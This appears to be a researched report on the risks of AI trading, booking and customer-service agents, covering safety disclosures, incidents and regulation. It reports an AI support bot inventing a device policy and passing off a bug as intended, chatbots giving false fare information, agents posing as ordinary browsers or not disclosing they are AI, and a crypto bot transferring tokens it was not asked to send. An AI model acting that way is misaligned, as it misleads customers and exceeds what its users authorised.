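| Chat | 12 | 1–3 in ordinary conversation | 43% |

The percentages come from the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The eight safety fields include guardrails, third-party testing and known incidents. Another version of the paper gives 60% for browser agents, 66% for enterprise agents and 44% for chat agents, which reverses the order of the first two but still leaves chat agents with the fewest blanks. The browser row covers only five agents, or 40 fields, so one field changes its result by 2.5 points.

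A blank field means the researchers found no public information, so the developer may have a safeguard that it hasn't described. But a customer or an outside assessor can't rely on a safeguard without evidence that it exists. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only four of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. The others had, at best, evaluations of the underlying model.

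Some differences between products directly affect travellers. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser continues on its own once given a task. Six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes it harder for an airline to count agent bookings or trace a mistake to the agent that made it. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

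The index excludes agents built for a single field, so it leaves out Robinhood's in-app agent, Booked AI's agent, Tara and Delta Concierge. It does include general products behind some of the agents compared here, such as Claude Code, which Robinhood's customers can connect to their accounts, and Salesforce's Agentforce, on which Southwest runs its service agent. But the researchers described the most capable agent that a client could easily set up on a platform like Agentforce, and Southwest's agent is much more limited and can't change bookings. The index also describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, before Robinhood opened its platform to agents and before Delta offered Concierge to all its members.

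### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints are the easiest data on errors to collect, but customers can't complain about errors they don't notice, such as a cheaper flight they were never shown or a refund they don't know the company owes them. Investors may also overlook a mistaken order that made money, even though Robinhood sends a notification for every trade.

A company can estimate how many errors never lead to a complaint by reviewing a random sample of conversations. Suppose an airline's agent handles a million conversations a year and 2,000 lead to a justified complaint. Reviewers check 1,000 conversations chosen at random and find 12 with a serious error. This suggests about 12,000 serious errors a year, with a plausible range of 6,000 to 21,000. Even if the true number were 6,000, two thirds of the errors would not have led to a complaint.

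Reviewers need more than the conversation. Colleen McCarthy's exchange with Delta Concierge would have looked fine to anyone who didn't open her booking, because the agent told her her flight home was safe. For a booking agent, reviewers would have to save the other fares available at the time. For a trading agent, they would need the instructions and news it read before each order.

Outsiders can rarely do such a review because the logs are confidential, often for good reason, since they contain customers' names, travel plans and account balances. Moss and colleagues relied on records shared by one adviser, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues on records shared by one software company. Companies with embarrassing records are less likely to share them, so published field studies may well make AI in these jobs look better than it usually is.

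## Incidents and disputes

Companies rarely publish their agents' mistakes, but the details can become public after a large loss or a lawsuit, when regulators and tribunals can ask for evidence. Angry customers also post screenshots. The most detailed records of trading failures predate today's language models, so they help show which faults are older than those models.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then rebounded quickly and closed 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to one large automated sale in their joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

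An investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index, to protect shares it already held against a fall in prices. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), puts their value at over $4 billion. A person could have managed the sale, but the firm used an algorithm. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

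Such a rule keeps a seller from dominating a calm market, but high volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, and the algorithm sold more in response, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. For example, if volume doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute only because the same contracts change hands more often, the algorithm sells 3,600 contracts a minute instead of 1,800, even though no new buyers want to keep them.

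The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to passages of the joint report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). In the last four and a half of those minutes, the price fell by more than 5%. The disruption spread to individual shares. Investors whose sales went through near the low took losses, and the later recovery benefited their buyers.

Chilton stresses that there was no single cause, because bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the market and buyers were scarce. The algorithm followed its instructions, which did not include a price limit. An investor who tells a language-model agent to "sell everything today" also sets no price limit. Unlike the 2010 algorithm, the agent could ask for one, but a tester would have to check whether it does.

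### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's software, by contrast, did something nobody had asked for. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

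Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the code that counted how many shares of an order SMARS had already traded. Without that count, Power Peg would never stop sending orders, but Knight didn't retest it. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused Power Peg's old switch to turn the new code on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

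The programme began on 1 August. From about 8 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't usually read such messages and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. While SMARS continued to trade, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the switch to start Power Peg on those servers too.

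Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

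The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. It also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. This comparison is especially useful for AI agents because it can catch an excessive order whatever caused it. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could also send wrong orders.

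### Lobstar Wilde

A language model was involved in a smaller loss in February 2026. Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built a bot called Lobstar Wilde using OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. He gave it a wallet with $50,000, access to cryptocurrency trading and an account on X. He describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the bot's name and gave the bot 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. The bot began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged online. Then its session crashed because the name in a tool request was longer than 200 characters. OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash started a new session and told the bot to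 catch up by reading its old conversations. The bot resumed the purchases and gifts but missed that it already owned 52 million tokens.

On 22 February, a man asked the bot for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat his uncle's tetanus. The bot bought about $300 worth of its tokens and only then checked its balance. It treated all 52 million tokens in the balance as part of this purchase and sent them to him. They were worth about $450,000 on paper.

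Pash found out when people began tagging him online. Nobody could reverse the transfer, but the recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large, quick sale. Pash hadn't paid for most of the tokens, so his loss was far smaller than the headline figure. He reports that the publicity brought in trading fees and that the wallet later held over $300,000.

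Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt, according to a press report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. There is no proof of this, but the bot earned money from the attention. Blockchain records support the account of the recipient's sale, but Pash is the only source for the explanation of the error.

### Old faults and new ones

If Pash's explanation is right, part of the cause was specific to language-model agents. The bot's only record of its earlier balance was text in a conversation, and when the model no longer had that text, it guessed a plausible figure. A conventional trading program would normally keep its positions in a database, and it wouldn't respond to a story about a sick uncle.

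However, the underlying fault is older. One part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. In both cases, the software sending out orders or money lacked information recorded elsewhere. A check outside the model could have stopped the bot's transfer by comparing it with the $300 purchase or by blocking any gift above $1,000.

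An article carried by Boston 25 News argues that common safeguards for retail trading agents wouldn't have stopped Lobstar Wilde, partly because the mistake happened before anyone could react. That is a good objection to relying on a person to watch the account, but not to an automatic limit, which blocks the transfer before it leaves the wallet.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customer service agents can cause losses without moving any money themselves. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept such requests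 after travel.

Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for return flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia and won a year later.

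In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers noted that the airline didn't explain why. The much-quoted phrase "a separate legal entity" is his summary of what the argument implied about the chatbot, and he called the idea "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to trust the linked page more than the chatbot or to check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

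Rivers therefore found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had carelessly given false information to a customer who reasonably relied on it and lost money. With taxes and charges, the bereavement fares would have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. The award didn't fully make up for the error, because Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at short notice at the full price.

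The case often appears in lists of AI hallucinations. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for instance, calls the bereavement policy fabricated. But Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee could have written the wrong answer or failed to update an old one.

Whether the error came from a faulty script or a language model didn't matter to Moffatt, but it affects how an assessor can detect it. A reviewer can find a faulty script by comparing the scripts with the policy, but finding a rule that a language model invents only occasionally takes repeated tests.

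The award was small and the tribunal had little authority. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, lawyers in South Africa, note that the decision doesn't bind South African courts, but they think those courts could accept its reasoning.

### An invented rule and an old script

A clearer example of hallucination involves Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere. In April 2025, Cursor began logging some users out when they switched devices. One user contacted customer support, and "Sam" replied by e-mail that each subscription covered one device "as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was an AI bot, and Cursor had no such rule.

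The user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, where other programmers, many of whom work on several machines, took it for official policy. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the error on Reddit three hours later. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations but gives no number. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that Cursor refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support e-mails.

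The logouts were caused by a bug that occurred on slow connections. Sam's answer was probably convincing because it explained a problem users were really having. It also presented the bug as intended behaviour. A company whose support agent does this can miss faults in its product, because customers who believe the explanation stop reporting them.

In early 2026, callers to Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, complained that its assistant, Olive, asked for their date of birth and then talked about its mother, who had supposedly been born in the same year. The remarks were scripted, though they looked like a hallucination. In a statement quoted in RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), Woolworths said that an employee had written the birthday responses several years earlier and that it had now removed them. The company had announced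 in January that it was working with Google to extend what Olive could do, but it didn't say whether this was related to the complaints.

Olive also got the prices of basic items wrong. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), information systems professor Uri Gal suggests that the cause was a weak connection to current price data. If he is right, removing the scripts did not fix the prices. For a shopper on a tight budget, wrong prices matter more than odd small talk, and they are harder to notice.

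The Air Canada, Cursor and Woolworths cases all became known because a customer saw the faulty reply. An incident is less likely to be discovered this way when a service agent reveals personal data or gives the wrong person access to an account. The victim isn't part of the conversation, and the person who receives the data may not want to report it.

### Why booking errors stay private

The booking mistakes described earlier, such as Tara's flights in the wrong week and Gemini's overpriced fare to Cancún, happened in journalists' trials and cost nobody any money. Colleen McCarthy reported losing a real flight, but she was dealing with Delta's service agent, not a booking agent of her own.

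Public disputes are likely to be rare even if booking agents often make mistakes. Few travellers use them to complete a purchase, and an approval step catches some errors. The remaining losses are mostly small and private. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing a claim for C$880, and few people would do that over an $80 overpayment. A traveller who confirmed the wrong date may also blame herself, particularly if she can't show what she asked for.

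A lack of publicly reported errors is weak evidence that booking agents are reliable. Suppose agents make 100,000 bookings a year and get 1% of them wrong. If travellers catch 80% of these errors when they confirm, 200 wrong bookings remain. If one in 200 affected travellers goes to a journalist or a court, the public hears of one case a year.

### How the losses differ

| Case | Size | Speed | Spread | Repair |
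|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Nearly 1,000 points on the Dow | Steepest fall in the futures took under five minutes | Futures and shares across the market | Prices largely recovered that day |
| Knight Capital | Over $460 million | About 45 minutes | 154 stocks, including other investors' trades | Knight took the loss on its positions |
| Lobstar Wilde | $450,000 on paper, about $40,000 in cash | A single transfer | One wallet, and the token's price | None, because the transfer was final |
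| Air Canada | C$650.88 | 89 days until the airline admitted the error | One known passenger | Compensation after 15 months |
| Cursor | Unknown number of cancellations | About three hours until the correction | Everyone who read and believed the posts | Public correction and one known refund |
| Woolworths | Wasted time, wrong prices of unknown cost | Weeks of complaints | Potentially any customer | Removal of the scripts |

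Stopping a faulty trading program quickly can greatly reduce the loss. If Knight's loss had grown steadily, stopping SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. A Robinhood agent can lose only the money in its own account, so a loss as large as Knight's would require many agents to fail together. If each of the 150,000 agent accounts held $3,000, the total would be $450 million.

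Switching off Air Canada's chatbot would have prevented further wrong answers but wouldn't have helped anyone who had already relied on one. The decision doesn't record how many other people received the same answer. If 40 passengers a week had relied on it during those 89 days and each had lost as much as Moffatt, the total would have been about C$330,000. To repair such an error, an airline has to search its stored conversations and contact the passengers it misinformed, because most of them wouldn't know that it owed them anything.

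Public attention helped Cursor's users because the correction appeared where they had read the false rule. A false answer given to a passenger in a private chat doesn't get this attention because other people can't see it.

When a flight-booking assistant buys the wrong ticket, the mistake usually harms only one person or family, and a prompt cancellation may cost nothing. But if a booking company's update makes its assistant misread dates, thousands of travellers can suffer the same small loss, and the company will find the error only by comparing tickets with what travellers requested.

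### What incident reports leave out

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents handled correctly. The Air Canada decision, for example, doesn't show how many questions about bereavement fares the chatbot answered. One wrong answer would be an error rate of 0.01% if it answered 10,000 questions and 10% if it answered ten.

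Journalists also choose cases that make good stories. In January 2024, a customer persuaded the chatbot of the delivery company DPD to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. The exchange spread widely online, although it harmed little except DPD's image. The assistant of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings made a potentially more dangerous mistake. Inside Retail reports that it gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, which is illegal for unlicensed people in Queensland. Ranking risks by press coverage would probably place the DPD incident above the Bunnings one.

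The explanations for these incidents often come from the people responsible, who know their systems best but also have reputations to protect. Woolworths explained Olive's remarks, Cursor explained the logouts, and Pash explained his bot's transfer. The record on Knight is stronger because the SEC investigated and published a detailed sequence of events, but the tribunal in Moffatt's case had to decide without knowing what kind of chatbot Air Canada used.

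Incident databases can collect many such accounts but can't make them more certain. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* is suitably cautious in saying that Cursor's bot "reportedly" invented the policy, but it doesn't say how many users cancelled. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes Lobstar Wilde's mistake to a misread request. In Pash's account, the bot understood the request but was wrong about its balance. An assessor who relied on the OECD entry might test how well a trading agent understands messages but not what it does after losing track of its holdings.

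## What laws, contracts and platforms require of each agent

When Knight Capital's trading software malfunctioned in 2012, a US rule already required the firm to block erroneous orders automatically. Laws and contracts are therefore better evidence of who must control an agent, and who pays when it fails, than of how well companies control it. Securities law has detailed rules for automated orders, but they bind firms rather than private investors. Booking agents need airlines' permission and are subject to payment law, while customer service agents fall mainly under older rules against misleading customers.

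### Automatic order controls

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have these controls if they trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must reject duplicate orders, orders that exceed a credit or capital limit, and orders with an implausible price or size. With few exceptions, the broker must manage these controls itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

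The EU's counterpart, RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a program sends. After a set number of runs, a strategy must stop until a member of staff switches it back on. The firm must monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. It must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.

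Neither rule binds a private investor who lets an agent trade his own money. His orders may still pass through a firm's controls before reaching an exchange, but those controls mainly protect the firm and the market. Suppose a broker rejects orders above $1 million and orders priced more than 10% away from the market. If an agent orders 100 shares at a normal price of $50 when the investor wanted only 10, the $5,000 order goes through because the controls check it against the broker's limits, not against what the investor wanted.

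A trading agent that chooses what to buy and when fits the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, which covers programs that set the details of orders with little or no human intervention. RTS 6 sets out the EU's requirements for investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading. A broker that offers such an agent in its own app would probably find it harder to argue that RTS 6 doesn't apply than a broker that only accepts orders from customers' outside assistants.

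US exchanges also halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, normally again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. These halts apply no matter who placed the orders, so they can interrupt a fall caused by thousands of small accounts. But they start only after a large fall, so they don't protect an investor whose agent buys the wrong share on a quiet day.

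### What brokers leave to the customer

Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade in its app by default, but they can turn approvals off and let the agent trade alone. Under Robinhood's terms, customers "assume all risk" for their agents' orders, and the company does not supervise or audit third-party agents. It also warns that AI-driven strategies can be hard to stop in real time.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places orders. An investor can tell the agent to run the simulation first, but the language model may still skip it. If the broker's software rejected every order that hadn't been simulated, this safeguard wouldn't depend on the model following the instruction.

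Robinhood wrote its *AI Agent Agreement* for employees testing its in-app agent before release, so customers' terms may differ. Testers could schedule tasks to run as often as once a minute. With approvals off, a scheduled task could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it. Pausing a task stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received.

That is weaker than the halt RTS 6 requires. Suppose an agent has placed 20 orders, each to buy $200 of shares if prices fall. An investor who switches the agent off as prices fall could still end up with $4,000 of shares unless he cancels the orders himself. The agreement also made testers responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, even if they hadn't intended it.

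Other brokers limit their agents in different ways. The table's middle column is based on Boston 25 News, and the right-hand column is this report's own assessment.

| Product | Limits described by the company | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account, a notification for each trade | With approvals off, any bad trade the account can pay for |
| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts | A bad order from an approved agent |
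| SoFi's Composer | Customer sets rules in advance and can test them on past prices | A mistake in the rules |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate account, limits on capital, assets and trade size | Several bad trades, each below the limit |
| Coinbase Advisor | Customer approves every action | A bad trade that the customer approves |
| Webull | No separate account described | A mistake that affects the customer's main account |

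Customers bear their own investment losses at all of these companies, even at Coinbase Advisor, which is a registered investment adviser with a legal duty to act in its clients' interest. According to the comparison website Finder, Coinbase compares using its other product to handing over a gift card rather than full access to an account. The comparison is accurate about the size of a loss but less so about privacy, at least at Robinhood, where an outside agent can read the customer's other accounts.

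US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with it, so a broker's customer agreement can't exempt it from Rule 15c3-5. But no general rule requires a broker to refund an authorised trade that loses money. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including $250,000 in cash, if a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't pay when an agent buys the wrong share through a solvent broker.

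### Unanswered questions in Washington

FINRA has described the risks of AI agents but has not added rules for them. Ruppert warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, lack specialist knowledge, or act in so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. He says existing rules apply to whatever technology a firm uses. Those rules bind brokers, so FINRA has no direct authority over a software company whose assistant a customer connects to a brokerage account.

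On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about trading agents. They asked whether the SEC required or recommended safeguards such as order-size limits and approval steps, and whether it had studied herding, prompt injection and false rumours. They also asked when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether a broker keeps all its duties when a customer uses a third-party agent.

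One of those duties comes from Regulation Best Interest, which requires a broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest. The duty generally doesn't cover trades that customers choose on their own. If Robinhood's in-app agent suggests a share, it isn't obvious whether Robinhood has made a recommendation. The employee agreement included a statement that the agent didn't give recommendations, but regulators look at what happened as well as the contract.

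The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of 13 August. It pointed out that such a letter is a request, and that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never.

Atkins had already given a partial answer in a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, where he said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". elmerdata.ai notes that this leaves open who deploys an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects the two. Robinhood can hardly deny that it deploys the agent in its own app, but it has a much stronger argument that it doesn't deploy an assistant the customer connects.

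SEC staff have since concentrated on firms' own use of AI. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that the agency announced in October 2026 that examiners would check whether algorithms give advice that fits investors' profiles and whether firms' controls match their public descriptions. That month, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, 2026). The chair of the CFTC, which oversees futures, also raised questions about trading agents in October, but those questions impose no obligations on brokers.

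### Britain's broader duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, has been more explicit. Under its guidance of 24 November 2026, regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it, according to The Paypers. The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments.

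Technology companies may need authorisation too if their agents give financial advice or provide payment services. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that the FCA named no company but issued its statement on the day Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain.

The Consumer Duty also requires British firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, asks whether a broker implicitly approves a particular agent by supporting connections to it, and expects the duty to make such agents more complicated for British firms than for American ones. A British broker with terms like Robinhood's might therefore have to explain why it lacked an obvious safeguard, even if the customer had accepted the risk.

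Only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on financial advice from general AI tools, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA wants AI providers to give clearer warnings. It is also extending firms' incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses, which could reveal mistakes that never lead to court cases or news coverage.

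However, tools that give general information rather than personal advice remain outside British financial regulation. The FCA told Parliament in October that it would use its existing powers before asking for more, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Four British regulators, including the FCA, take a similar approach to agents in general and hold organisations responsible for the agents they deploy, according to Poultney's *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (2026).

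### Companies that refuse outside agents

A booking agent can do everything its traveller wants and still break the seller's rules. United's ban of November 2026 also covers agents that go through travel agencies and price-comparison sites, and travel agencies need United's permission to use their own AI tools. Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* cites an Aviation Business News report that the airline has changed its contract with passengers so that it can cancel reservations managed by AI without notice. United promised to honour bookings that agents made before 11 November. A traveller whose agent books later could lose her reservation, even if the flight and price are what she wanted.

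United's main argument is security. An agent with a customer's login details could expose them, buy something she doesn't want or spend her frequent-flyer miles. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, also sees a commercial motive. He told CBS News that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary or the cost of searches by large numbers of bots (*United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "To be honest, I don't want to create another middleman," according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*.

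JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, suggested that airlines partly fear that AI intermediaries will eventually demand payment for bookings. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026) reports that other critics accused United of a double standard because it uses AI in its own customer service. United can test and limit its own agent but not third-party agents, which weakens that accusation. A better objection is that the ban also covers agents that never receive a password or a card number. United could allow those individually, but it isn't yet clear how readily it will.

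JPMorgan Chase had barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts a month earlier, according to PYMNTS. Amazon blocks Muse, while Walmart has a partnership with it, according to The Indian Express's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform over security concerns*. Southwest lets ChatGPT users view its flights and continue to its website. An agent's usefulness therefore depends partly on agreements that its developer doesn't control and that a supplier can end suddenly.

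A US lawsuit may help decide whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to use the customer's account on a platform. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them. Amazon relied partly on the federal law against computer hacking, which prohibits unauthorised access. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer.

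In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Comet probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the injunction later that month. Neither decision settled the dispute. If courts eventually accept Amazon's argument, an airline could treat an agent it has banned as an intruder, even if the traveller gave the agent her password.

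### One approval for one payment

Booked AI's agent made a live booking in November under a safer arrangement, in which Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system linked the payment to the flight and fare that the customer had approved. According to The Paypers, the payment would have failed if the details hadn't matched the approval, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval.

This is much stricter than a spending limit. Robinhood (2026) introduced a virtual card for agents that lets customers set a limit and, if they choose, approve purchases manually. With a $500 limit and no manual approval, an agent can still buy the wrong ticket if it costs less than $500.

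Verifiable Intent can't show whether a user approved a purchase by mistake. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight on 12 June, and the agent offers one on 12 July for $420. If she overlooks the month and confirms, the payment matches her approval exactly. The record would protect the airline if she disputed the charge, although it would also help her show what the agent had offered.

In the US, a customer may be able to cancel a flight that an agent booked for her. A federal rule requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking for a full refund. The rule covers non-refundable tickets, but only those booked at least seven days before departure. For example, if an agent books at 8 p.m. on 1 June for a flight on 20 June, an airline that has chosen the refund option must allow free cancellation until 8 p.m. on 2 June. The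 rule would not cover a flight on 5 June booked at the same time.

The rule also doesn't entitle travellers to a free change of date, so someone who cancels to change dates has to buy again at the current fare. It applies to bookings made directly with an airline, and independent booking companies don't have to offer the same terms. EU consumers have no equivalent for flights, because the general 14-day right to cancel online purchases excludes passenger transport.

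If a traveller notices a wrong ticket too late, card law will probably not help her. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gained nothing from it. The traveller gave the agent some authority when she connected her card, so the purchase probably counts as authorised. She can dispute a charge for something the seller failed to deliver, but the airline delivered the ticket it sold.

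| What happens | Does the approval check stop it? | Who probably pays in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $480 after the traveller approved $420 | Yes | Nobody, because the payment fails |
| The agent offers the wrong date and the traveller approves it | No | The traveller, unless she cancels in time or the booking company compensates her |
| The agent buys the wrong ticket within a general spending limit | No, because there is no specific approval | The traveller, with the same exceptions |
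| A thief uses the traveller's card number on another website | No | The card issuer or the seller, apart from up to $50 |

Payment law in Britain may also have to change. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on how customers consent to agents' transactions. Existing rules often require payers to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone, which is difficult when an agent buys something while they are asleep.

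### Promises a service agent had no authority to make

A company usually can't avoid responsibility for a false statement by blaming its software. Air Canada tried this defence in Moffatt's case and lost. In common-law countries such as Canada and Britain, a customer who claims negligent misrepresentation generally has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it carelessly told her something false, and that she reasonably relied on it and lost money. EU law also prohibits misleading statements that cause an average consumer to buy something she otherwise wouldn't have, even if the company didn't mean to mislead anyone.

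An American passenger might have a harder time than Moffatt did. A 1978 federal law blocks many state-law claims about airlines' prices and services, though claims that an airline breached its own contract can still succeed. She may therefore do better by arguing that the airline broke a promise than by arguing that it carelessly gave her wrong information. The US Department of Transportation can also act against airlines that deceive customers.

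If an airline allows its agent to waive fees of up to $150 and the agent promises a passenger a $300 waiver, the airline might argue that the agent had no authority to promise that much. With human employees, this defence often fails because of apparent authority, a doctrine that binds a company to an employee's promise if the company's own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe that the employee could make it. A passenger who can't see the limit has little reason to suspect that a $300 waiver exceeds it.

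Kolt noted that US agency law doesn't normally treat software as an agent, but this may not help the airline. A court could treat the reply as the airline's own statement, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's website. The airline would have a better defence if the promise was absurd, such as free flights for life, or if the passenger had tricked the agent into making it. A warning that the agent can make mistakes may help a little, but less if the airline directs passengers to the agent for this kind of question.

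A limit in the refund tool would stop the agent from paying out $300 but not from promising it. If a court enforced the promise, the airline would owe the money anyway, so it also has to control what the agent tells customers.

A passenger who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system can sometimes undo the result under a model law on electronic transactions that nearly every US state has adopted. She must report the mistake promptly, and the system must have given her no chance to prevent or correct it. This gives companies a legal reason to ask for confirmation before they cancel a trip.

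### Telling customers about AI and letting them reach a person

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. An airline with its own branded assistant may be the provider even if it uses another company's model. For a large company, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

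This duty to disclose matters because a company can lose sales when its bot says it is AI, as Luo and colleagues found with their sales bot. The duty also protects people who aren't customers. If a traveller's agent phoned an airline in the EU to chase a refund, as Ixigo's voice bots do in India, the employee who answered would have to be told that the caller was AI, unless they could already tell.

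None of the three agents is high-risk under the AI Act merely because of its main job. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading shares, booking flights or ordinary customer service. All three agents are therefore mainly subject to the disclosure duty, and the developers of the underlying general models have separate obligations. A trading agent could lose someone's savings and still fall outside the high-risk rules, so an assessor shouldn't treat the Act's categories as a ranking of possible losses.

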